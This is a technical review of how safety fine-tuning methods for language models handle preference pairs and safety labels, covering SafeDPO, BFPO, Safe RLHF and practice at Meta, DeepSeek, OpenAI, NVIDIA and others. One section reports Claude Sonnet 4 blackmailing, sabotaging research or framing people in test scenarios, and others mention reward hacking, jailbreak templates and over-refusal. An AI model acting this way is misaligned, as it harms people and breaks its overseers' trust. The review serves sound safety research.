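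One defence is to mix safety examples into the customer's data, as Bianchi and colleagues did with general instructions. With 100 safety examples, the harmful score was 16.7%. It rose to 37.5% when the harmful share of the customer's data increased to 25%, because the harmful examples increasingly offset the safety examples.

SafeGrad removes the conflict at each training step. It computes one gradient for the customer's data, g_user, and one for the safety examples, g_safe. If their product g_user·g_safe is negative, the customer's data are making the model less safe, and SafeGrad replaces g_user with

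g_user − (g_user·g_safe / g_safe·g_safe) · g_safe

If g_user is (3, −2) and g_safe is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). This keeps the customer's task gradient in the first direction and removes the component that opposed safety. SafeGrad then adds g_safe, multiplied by a weight ρ. The harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% as the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, and accuracy on film reviews was about half a point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

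Yi and colleagues also changed what the model learns from each safety example. They trained it to match the original safe model's probabilities for every possible next token, using the KL divergence, whereas the usual method trains it to imitate the text of a refusal. With ten safety examples, matching the probabilities gave a harmful score of 4.6%, against 31.5% for imitating the refusals. Both versions removed conflicting gradients, so the difference comes from the training signal.

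Imitation needed at least 100 examples to reach a comparable score. Even with that many, it scored 11.7% when 20% of the customer's data was harmful, while matching scored 4.4%. Matching used about twice as much compute because the safe model also has to process every safety example.

These tests kept the safety examples in the training mix throughout. They show that mixing in a few safety examples can preserve safety, but not how long earlier safety training would last without them. Yi and colleagues also did not measure needless refusals.

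### Why a richer signal can replace examples

Suppose a harmful request has a recorded refusal that begins with "I", and only three first words are possible. The numbers in the table are invented. Each push is how much a small training step changes the raw score used to compute that word's probability, up to a common factor.

| First word | Safe model | Model in training | Push from imitating "I" | Push from matching probabilities |
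|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Sorry | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.19 |
| Sure | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.39 |

Imitation and matching lower the probability of "Sure" by about the same amount. But imitation also lowers the probability of "Sorry", which would begin an equally good refusal, while matching raises the probability of both ways of refusing.

More examples would correct this. If the safe model wrote many refusals, 29% would begin with "Sorry", and the average push from imitation would approach the last column. With only ten refusals, that share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Matching uses the exact probabilities at every position in the response, starting with the first example.

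A higher weight does not have this effect because it multiplies all three pushes from imitation by the same number. The mistaken push against "Sorry" therefore grows along with the useful one against "Sure". Class weights have the same limitation.

In Yi and colleagues' experiments, raising the weight ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score only from 4.4% to 3.4% and reduced accuracy on the customer's task by 1.1 points. This is weak evidence about weighting in general, because those runs already used the richer signal, which left little room to improve. Nobody tested whether a higher weight would have made the ten imitated refusals more effective.

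Matching the safe model's probabilities also copies its faults. If a newly discovered trick makes the safe model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", matching preserves that failure. The developer then needs a corrected response or a better teacher, such as SafeSteer's. The method works with only ten prompts because the model already refuses many other harmful requests, and the training only has to preserve that behavior.

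### Ordering preference pairs by difficulty

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried to improve DPO by training on easy pairs first. They had to clean the data beforehand, because a judge model rated the preferred response unsafe in 82.2% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and the rejected response safe in 87.2% of Anthropic-HH pairs. They kept only the roughly 11,000 pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Uncleaned pairs may help explain why DPO raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 3.75% to 15.76% in Li and colleagues' SafeSteer comparison.

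The starting models were versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the ability to refuse. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer to the prompt was closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. The full method trains in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model.

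The table gives the average share of harmful responses over three models and three sets of harmful prompts that differ from the training data.

| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | 13.9% |
| Three stages with new reference models | 19.1% |
| Three stages and growing pools | 9.9% |

Needless refusals on XSTest stayed at or near zero, although nearly all the pairs must have concerned harmful prompts, as in the Singlish study. The result may have been better here because the safe responses came from varied sources and were not all refusals.

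On both models tested, the full method with 75% of the pairs matched or beat standard DPO with all of them. With 50%, it beat standard DPO on the full set for Llama but did worse for Qwen. Kumar and colleagues did not run standard DPO on 75% of the pairs, so fewer pairs may have been enough partly because some were redundant, as with the random sample of TRIDENT-Edge.

The growing pool also weights the pairs, because training uses some more often than others. After a fraction t of a stage, the pool holds roughly the easiest fraction √t of the pairs. Let d be a pair's place in the order, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If each batch is a random draw from the pool, the pair comes up about 2(1 − d) times as often as the average pair. The easiest pairs get double weight and the hardest almost none. None of the comparisons used these weights with the pairs in random order, so the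 benefit could come from the order, the weights or both.

Each new reference model resets the implicit rewards to zero, so training can keep lowering the probability of unsafe responses after standard DPO would have nearly stopped. By the end of training, the log-probability of unsafe responses had dropped in total about three times as much as with standard DPO.

The method reduced harmful responses by about three quarters for both rare and common kinds of harm. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. In the other categories, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%.

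### Training on cases that resemble the test

A small dataset can also improve a test score without making the model much safer elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, which had already gone through safety training, misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios.

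Anthropic first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Binary labels for conduct would not distinguish responses with these explanations from those without them, and preference pairs would do so only if the judge favored the explanations. Anthropic's preference model did not reliably score them higher. Choosing training responses by its scores worked worse than simply checking that the assistant had behaved well.

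Training on these scenarios did not improve the results of separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour in the original scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test did. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall in the audits.

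Most of this improvement came from the quality of the responses. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act. A model trained on data made without that step misbehaved in 19% of the scenarios, nearly as often as before training.

In a further experiment, a smaller model learned from documents about the constitution and from good example conversations, then went through reinforcement learning. The improvement lasted and grew. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which makes this a much easier test than SafeGrad's, in which the customer's data was harmful. Neither experiment tests the more common case, in which a developer trains a safe model for a long time on ordinary tasks without safety examples.

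## Methods that add safety labels to preference pairs

Most of the experiments so far used either preference pairs or binary labels, but developers can collect both, as the BeaverTails team did. Several methods train on both, using the labels to identify responses that break the rules and the pairs to rank acceptable ones.

### A zero point for harm

For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues train two scoring models. The reward model learns from comparisons of helpfulness. The cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, learns from comparisons of harmlessness and from safety labels. Suppose annotators judged response A more harmful than response B. Let c be the cost model's score, and let s be 1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for the pair is

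−log σ(c(A) − c(B)) − log σ(s_A · c(A)) − log σ(s_B · c(B))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The other two terms are the cross-entropy of a safe/unsafe classifier, and they determine the zero point of the scores.

Dai and colleagues derive these two terms from the imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost they set to 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a response y is more harmful than the imaginary one is σ(c(y) − 0) = σ(c(y)). Nobody has to write the imaginary response, because the formula uses only its cost.

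The partial and the full instructions for breaking into the wifi are both labelled unsafe. If their costs are 1 and 3, the loss is 0.49. If their costs are −3 and −1, the loss is 4.49. The first term is 0.13 in both cases, so a cost model trained only on pairs could learn either set of scores.

Safe RLHF needs its cost scores to have a fixed zero because its reinforcement learning stage maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit measured from that zero. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The algorithm multiplies the cost by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

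Dai and colleagues also tested leaving out each kind of data. When they used only a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the labels, the algorithm cannot adjust the penalty weight, so the developer has to fix it in advance. None of the seven fixed weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one. These results suggest that both kinds of data help, but each test also changed how reinforcement learning used the scores.

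Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that a classifier may do worse because its probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, which gives reinforcement learning little signal to distinguish mild violations from severe ones. They again combine a classification loss with a pairwise loss, and their reward model also reads a written safety policy. Each pair consists of a single response judged under a strict and a lenient version of the same rule, so they need neither a second response nor new human judgements. One rare failure can therefore yield several pairs, which can teach the reward model the boundary between what a policy allows and what it forbids.

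### SafeDPO: swapping the unsafe winners

A limit on the average cost still allows an occasional severe failure. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter goal, that the model never give an unsafe response. It sets the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity, which gives these responses probability 0 in the formula for the best model that DPO is derived from.

With these rewards, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. The method can therefore use the labels to correct pairs that annotators ranked only for helpfulness:

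| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the order | No |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the order | Yes |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the two | Yes |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair | – |

It then trains with the DPO loss. For the mixed pairs (one safe response and one unsafe), the loss includes a margin Δ:

−log σ(r₊ − r₋ − Δ)

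The main experiments used Δ = 10. At the start of training, this raises the gradient factor of a mixed pair from 0.5 to almost 1. The effect is larger later in training. When the safe response's reward is higher by 5, ordinary DPO has nearly stopped learning from the pair, with a factor of 0.007, while the factor with the margin is still 0.993.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The first two columns of results below come from the Safe RLHF team's scoring models. Helpfulness is rescaled so that the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness pairs scores 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. SACPO trains for helpfulness first and safety second.

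| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses | XSTest: harmful prompts handled safely | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 0.00 | 45.5% | – | – |
| DPO, helpfulness pairs | 10.00 | 37.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, helpfulness pairs with a safe winner | 9.08 | 49.8% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness pairs | 0.52 | 75.7% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
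| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.6% | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO was the safest method on both tests, and training took about 23 minutes, compared with nearly ten hours for Safe RLHF. On XSTest, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF, but it refused about four times as many harmless prompts, a difference of 23.

Human judges found a much smaller safety advantage. Five annotators judged two responses from each model to 100 test questions, and rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's as safe, a difference of about two responses in 200. The two methods tied on helpfulness at about 50%. The starting model scored much higher, at 86.8%, because annotators were instructed to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked.

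Using the safety labels only to remove pairs with an unsafe winner raised the share of safe responses from 37.6% to 49.8%. Swapping the winner and loser in these pairs works much better than removing them, because the pairs become examples of what to avoid. Even without a margin, SafeDPO was about as safe as Safe RLHF.

Kim and colleagues also added the margin to the other versions of DPO and concluded that it cannot replace the swap. This is clearly right for helpfulness pairs, where a margin of 10 brought the share of safe responses to only 51.6%, but the same margin brought it to 93.9% with harmlessness pairs. If the annotators followed the BeaverTails rule of ranking every safe response above every unsafe one, harmlessness pairs already have the order that SafeDPO creates by swapping. SafeDPO's practical benefit would then be that developers can skip the harmlessness comparisons, on which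 the BeaverTails annotators agreed least.

### A target for each kind of pair

SafeDPO gives the two kinds of mixed pair the same treatment and discards pairs of two unsafe responses. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO), instead give each of the four kinds its own target. With S equal to 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the label for a pair is

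g = 1.5 · S(more helpful) − 0.5 · S(less helpful) − 0.5

Let h be the log of how much the more helpful response has gained in probability relative to the less helpful one since the start of training. The loss is (h − g/τ)², and τ is 0.01, so each label corresponds to a target for h:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label g | Target for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 100 |
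| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 50 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | −50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | −100 |

DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens, but BFPO's rises again if the gap exceeds its target. When both responses are unsafe, BFPO favours the less helpful one, for example the partial break-in instructions over the full ones. This reduces the harm somewhat, although ideally the model would give neither.

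Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, which they treated as safe, and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared BFPO with DPO and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). IPO uses a squared loss, as BFPO does, but gives every pair the same positive target. They measured helpfulness by win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests responses to general instructions. The last column gives the share of harmless responses to prompts that try to elicit harmful text.

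| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both | 13.33 | 95.2% |

BFPO raised the share of harmless responses by 55.5 points over DPO on the same data. IPO, which also uses a squared loss but no graded labels, raised it by 50 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the squared loss. Part of the remaining 5.5 points comes from using batches with equal numbers of pairs from the helpfulness and safety data. In runs without the constant −0.5 in the label, mixing the data at random instead lowered harmlessness from 92.9% to 88.8% and raised helpfulness from 12.76 to 15.59. Zhang and colleagues did not test over-refusal.

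The graded labels look more useful in a second experiment, which started from Zephyr-7B, a chat model that often complied with harmful requests. Zephyr generated two responses to each of 9,000 harmful prompts, a classifier labelled the responses, and Zhang and colleagues kept the roughly 1,500 prompts that had produced a harmful one. Training on these prompts with BFPO raised the share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8%, compared with 74.4% for DPO and 72.8% for IPO. The BFPO model was also slightly more helpful than the other two.

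Pairs in which both responses are harmful may explain part of this gap. The only ranking available for them was a model's judgement of which response was more helpful. If DPO and IPO used that ranking, they trained Zephyr towards the more detailed harmful answer.

### Safety alignment as ratio matching

The margin in SafeDPO looks like an arbitrary addition, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive it from a penalty on unsafe responses. They subtract a constant C from the helpfulness reward of every unsafe response. For two responses A and B, the best model under this reward gives A and B in the ratio

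(π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · e^(−C(u_A − u_B)/β)

Here p is the share of people who find A more helpful, and u is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Suppose A gives the break-in instructions and B declines. Suppose also that the reference model gives both responses equally often, 80% of people find A more helpful, and β is 1. Without the penalty, the best model gives the instructions four times as often as the refusal. With C = 3, it gives them one fifth as often as the refusal.

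Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) trains the model to match this ratio. Any strictly convex function can measure the mismatch, using the gap between the function and its tangent line, and each function gives a different loss. A logistic function gives SafeDPO's loss, with C as the margin.

BSO uses the same swaps and discards as SafeDPO. Nguyen and colleagues present these as a way to get the effect of a very large C without making training unstable, but swapping seems to do more than raising C would. If a pair with an unsafe winner keeps its original order, the logistic loss still pushes the unsafe response up, though weakly (the gradient factor is 0.007 at C = 5). The formula reverses the order only when the data also contain judgements in favour of the safe response, and most datasets have only one judgement per pair.

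For their own method, Nguyen and colleagues choose a function that gives mixed pairs much more weight. At the start of training, the gradient factor for a mixed pair is

(e^(C(1+λ)) + e^(−Cλ)) / 4

λ controls how strongly the method amplifies these pairs. The factor is 0.5 for two safe responses. For a mixed pair, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ at the preferred settings of C = 30 and λ = 0.2. Training also caps the length of each gradient, so a single mixed pair determines the direction of the whole training step unless the software also limits this factor.

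On Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, BSO scored higher than SFT, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and safety. On the Qwen model it was only slightly safer than SafeDPO, and the tuning of C and λ could explain that gap. Both settings had a narrow useful range. Results got worse at C = 40 and above, and helpfulness and safety both collapsed once λ reached 0.6. Weighting the mixed pairs very heavily therefore made the model less safe as well as less helpful.

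### When one response in a hundred is unsafe

Unsafe responses were common in all of these experiments. In Kim and colleagues' tests, their starting model gave unsafe responses 54.5% of the time, and Dai and colleagues' starting model did so 53.08% of the time.

The running example is a much harder case. Its 10,000 responses answer 10,000 different prompts, so it contains no pairs, and SafeDPO, BFPO and BSO cannot use it at all. Suppose the developer had instead collected two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. If failures occur independently, the pairs divide as follows:

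| Share of responses that are unsafe | Both safe | Mixed | Both unsafe | Mixed pairs' share of SafeDPO's initial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1,104 | 2,491 | 1,405 | 82% |
| 1% | 4,900 | 99 | 0 or 1 | 4% |

At a 1% failure rate, SafeDPO would swap about 50 pairs if the unsafe response were the more helpful one half the time, and at most 99. At least 98% of the pairs would keep their original order, and nearly all of those would be ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The last column multiplies the number of pairs by their gradient factor at the start of training. The mixed pairs start with much less total influence than the other pairs, but they gain influence later because the margin keeps their factor near 1 while the other pairs' factors fall.

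BFPO begins in the same position, since its targets initially push a mixed pair twice as hard as a pair of two safe responses. Filling half of each batch with safety data helps only if those data contain enough unsafe responses. Keeping only prompts with a failure, as was done for Zephyr, would work better, but at a 1% failure rate, finding 1,500 such prompts would require searching about 75,000 prompts instead of 9,000.

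When failures cluster on certain prompts, SafeDPO also discards most of those failures. Suppose the model fails 90% of the time on about 56 prompts and never on the others. Of the 5,000 pairs, about 45 then have two unsafe responses and only ten are mixed. SafeDPO drops the pairs with two unsafe responses, so training loses 90 of the 100 unsafe responses. If a new trick always gets an unsafe response, training loses all of them. SafeDPO's proof assumes that the reference model gives every prompt some minimum probability of a safe response, but a refusal that occurs once in a billion attempts satisfies this assumption even if it never appears in the data.

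Pairs of two safe responses can also cause problems. A mostly safe model usually produces two refusals to a harmful prompt, and SafeDPO trains on such pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. In the likelihood displacement experiment described earlier, similar pairs made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often. SafeDPO's tests would not have revealed this problem, because the starting model's responses were unsafe more than half the time.

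A single margin also treats all kinds of harm alike. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) report in *Cat-DPO* that models trained with a uniform safety signal can look safe on average while being relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. Their method gives each category its own margin, which adapts during training. This should help with kinds of failure that training has neglected, if the data contain some examples of them.

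### Separate terms for pairs and labels

The problems with discarded failures and pairs of refusals arise because these methods use the labels only to modify pairs. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSA, a method that keeps safety labels separate from preference pairs. PreSA is for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to control a machine or a simulation from a fixed set of recordings. Annotators compare pairs of short recordings by how well the system performed, and label each recording as safe or unsafe.

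A pairwise loss learns from the comparisons. The safety labels go into a second loss, modelled on KTO:

λ_S · average over safe recordings of (1 − σ(v − z)) + λ_U · average over unsafe recordings of (1 − σ(z − v))

The score v serves as the implicit reward. It sums the log ratio of each recorded action's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the reference policy, with less weight on later actions. The threshold z is the average score over the recordings. PreSA treats the safety loss as a constraint and adjusts its weight during training, much as Safe RLHF adjusts its penalty on cost, but it needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. Gong and colleagues report that it learned safe behaviour with high rewards on control tasks and outperformed competing methods that had access to the true rewards and costs.

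PreSA has two weaknesses when unsafe recordings are rare. Its threshold favours the larger class, like the batch average that Jindal and colleagues used, and its class weights may overcorrect by giving the unsafe class too much weight. Gong and colleagues set these weights by a rule like KTO's, which holds λ_S · n_S / (λ_U · n_U) at a chosen value, where n_S and n_U are the numbers of safe and unsafe recordings. But the loss as written already gives the classes equal weight by averaging each one separately. With 9,900 safe and 100 unsafe recordings and a chosen value of 1, the unsafe class would get 99 times the total weight of the safe class. A developer who averages each class separately should leave the class sizes out of the weights.

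The same division would suit a language model, with DPO for the pairs and KTO or BCO for the labels. Every labelled response could then contribute, including all 10,000 in the running example. The label term would make two unsafe responses to the same prompt both less likely, and two refusals both more likely. It is less certain how much the pairs would add to the model's safety, because the experiments with SafeDPO, BFPO and BSO did not include KTO or BCO trained on the labels alone. The main evidence is still Dai and colleagues' test with a safety classifier.

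## What AI companies use in released models

AI companies have trained released models on both binary labels and preference pairs. DeepSeek used binary labels for its safety reward, Meta and NVIDIA used preference pairs, and OpenAI and Reflection score each response on its own. Most of their reports omit relevant details, such as how many of the training responses were unsafe. None of the reports found compares labels with pairs while keeping everything else the same. A company's choice therefore shows that a method worked well enough for the company to release the model, but not that the other method would have done worse.

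### Llama 2: pairs with safety labels attached

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained two reward models on preference pairs. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model might do badly at both. For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and chose the safer of two responses.

Meta also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs, only the preferred response was safe; in 47%, both were safe; and in 35%, both were unsafe. Meta avoided a shortage of unsafe examples by choosing prompts that provoked them, and 44% of the responses in the safety data were unsafe.

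When Meta added a loss term that used the labels to teach the safety model to separate safe from unsafe responses, the share of unsafe responses it caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at ranking pairs hardly changed, from 63.7% to 64.5%. From the pairs, the model had learned how to rank responses but not where the boundary between safe and unsafe lay. The Safe RLHF cost model also uses labels to learn that boundary.

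Meta needed that boundary during reinforcement learning. It replaced the helpfulness score with the safety score on prompts tagged as risky, and on any response with a safety score below 0.15. Meta therefore used the safety model partly to classify single responses, although the model had learned mainly from pairs.

The safety model was trained on 90% safety pairs and 10% helpfulness pairs. Meta found that the helpfulness pairs especially improved accuracy when both responses were safe. This is plausible because two safe responses differ mostly in quality, and a model learns little about quality from safety pairs.

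Meta also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples, while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples. As safety data increased, the lowest safety scores gradually disappeared and average helpfulness stayed the same. Needless refusals became more common, but the rate on ordinary prompts was still only about 0.05%. It was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The test can't show how much the unsafe examples themselves contributed, because it removed harmful prompts and judgements together and Meta's own reward models did the scoring.

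### DeepSeek-R1: pairs for helpfulness, labels for safety

DeepSeek separated the two methods more sharply, using preference pairs for helpfulness and binary labels for safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs. Another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. A supplement loosely describes both models as trained on "ranked responses", but the main text contrasts the helpfulness model's pairwise loss with the safety model's pointwise loss.

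The paper doesn't explain the split. One likely reason is that a response either breaks a written safety rule or doesn't, while helpfulness has no natural cut-off. Another difference is that the helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model also scores the reasoning, so it can penalise dangerous details that appear only there.

In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek divided its general prompts into 66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for safety, and scored responses to each set only with that set's reward. On safety prompts, nothing explicitly rewarded a helpful refusal over a curt one. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of improving.

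The learning algorithm then turns the single scores back into comparisons. It samples 16 responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose safe responses score 1, unsafe ones score 0, and one of the 16 is unsafe. The unsafe response gets −3.87 and each safe one gets +0.26. The 15 positive values add up to 3.87, so both classes have equal total weight, as if the developer had given unsafe responses a class weight of 15.

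The failure rate on the prompt determines that weight, so nobody has to choose it. But if all 16 responses score the same, the group contributes nothing, and at a failure rate of 1% that happens 85% of the time. DeepSeek's actual reward model presumably gives graded scores, so 16 safe responses will have slightly different scores. Dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies those differences, whether or not they are meaningful.

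### OpenAI: helpfulness multiplied by safety

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 learned from a reward that depended on whether the model correctly refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Two scores between 0 and 1 measure how helpful a response is (h) and how well it follows the safety policy (s), and the reward is their product:

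reward = h · s

Severe violations get a safety score of 0, and mild ones get an intermediate score. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative. The scores below are invented for the earlier question about getting onto a neighbour's wifi.

| Response | h | s | Reward h · s | Reward for refusing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 |
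| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Refusal that suggests asking for a guest password | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Useful answer with a mild violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0 |

The old reward gives both refusals the same score, a defect it shares with binary safety labels. The product is higher for the helpful refusal. But it can also be higher for a mild violation than for a fully safe response, as in the last row, so safety is a strict constraint only for violations that score close to 0.

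The change also moved attention from the prompt to the response. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more malicious. OpenAI accordingly rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether the response would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user was seeking help with wrongdoing.

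Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the new training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear, and made little difference to safety when it was plainly benign or malicious. Violations increased slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but unsafe responses were less severe overall.

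Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which scores a flat refusal 1, safety education 2 and a concrete alternative 3. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provide better evidence. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old version's, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

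Both versions learned from rewards for single responses, so the experiment is not evidence about preference pairs. It also can't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the SFT examples changed along with the reward. The description of the method leaves out how OpenAI trained the two scoring models, which may have learned from labels, graded scores or pairs.

Anthropic seems to have balanced its preferences in the same way. Yuan and colleagues cite its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which says Anthropic preferred responses that both followed the policy and were more helpful.

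### Reports from late 2025 and 2026

Reflection, a developer of openly available models, uses a pass-or-fail reward. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that classifies each response as an answer, a refusal or a pivot (a redirection to something safer). Refusals and pivots pass on harmful tasks, and only answers pass on harmless ones. Needless refusals therefore fail, whereas a label based only on safety would pass them.

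Reflection repeatedly trained a model, searched for prompts that made it comply with harmful requests or refuse needlessly, and added those prompts to the data. In the final version, safety examples made up 1.6% of the SFT data for the model that Reflection trained for safety and alignment. For reinforcement learning, Reflection dropped the tasks that the model already handled reliably and gave safety examples a fixed 5% share. Selecting data this way acts partly like a class weight, because it concentrates training on prompts that still produce failures.

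Rewarding answers to harmless prompts did not prevent over-refusal. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The mix contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which may explain the shift toward refusal, but the report includes no run with a different ratio.

Reflection then trained the released model to imitate both the safety model and a separate model trained for capability. This partly reversed the drift, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. On Reflection's own conversational test, the released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. In an earlier version, increasing the model's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same training data cut over-refusal by 48.7%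 but also lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

NVIDIA chose pairs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how it built them for both kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | Unsafe, often produced with a jailbreak template |
| Harmless | Ordinary safe answer | Needless refusal, produced with a refusal template |

A jailbreak is a wording that gets past a model's safety training. The second row adds pairs for harmless prompts, which DPO lacked in the Singlish experiment. NVIDIA also generated failures deliberately instead of waiting for rare ones. None of these pairs compares two good refusals, so training on them should avoid the likelihood displacement that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less safe.

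Much of the information in these pairs comes from judgements of single responses. A moderation classifier checks whether each response is safe, and each pair then combines one acceptable response with one unacceptable one. The same material could train a pointwise model with little extra work. In either version, templates can leave recognisable wording, which a reward model could learn instead of the fault. NVIDIA drew responses from five models to make them more varied.

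*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) continued the pairwise approach, using a safety dataset from the same family. A reward model compares every pair of the model's sampled responses to a prompt. With 16 responses, that would take 120 comparisons, whereas DeepSeek's safety model needs 16 scores. The extra computation allows finer distinctions between good responses, but if nearly all the responses are safe, most comparisons are about style and quality.

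NVIDIA also added a written policy to its safety data for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), specifying whether the model should offer resources such as a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer only the harmless part of a request. OpenAI's SFT data for safe-completions similarly distinguish full answers, limited answers and refusals with alternatives. A safe label doesn't indicate which kind of response is right for a prompt, and a preference pair does so only if the rejected response is of the wrong kind.

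### Training on users' reactions

The judgements described so far came from paid annotators or from models following instructions. Users of a chat product supply binary labels for free, and in far greater numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a Llama model on one such signal, the "Love reaction", a heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a response.

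Only about 0.1% of responses got a Love reaction. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one, then trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get a Love reaction. This oversampling multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 111, so a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%. But the ranking of responses, which training depends on, should be largely unaffected.

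The rare class here is the desirable one, whereas in safety problems it is usually the unsafe one. The negative labels are unreliable, because they cover every response without a Love reaction, and most users who like an answer never react to it. Even so, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the model.

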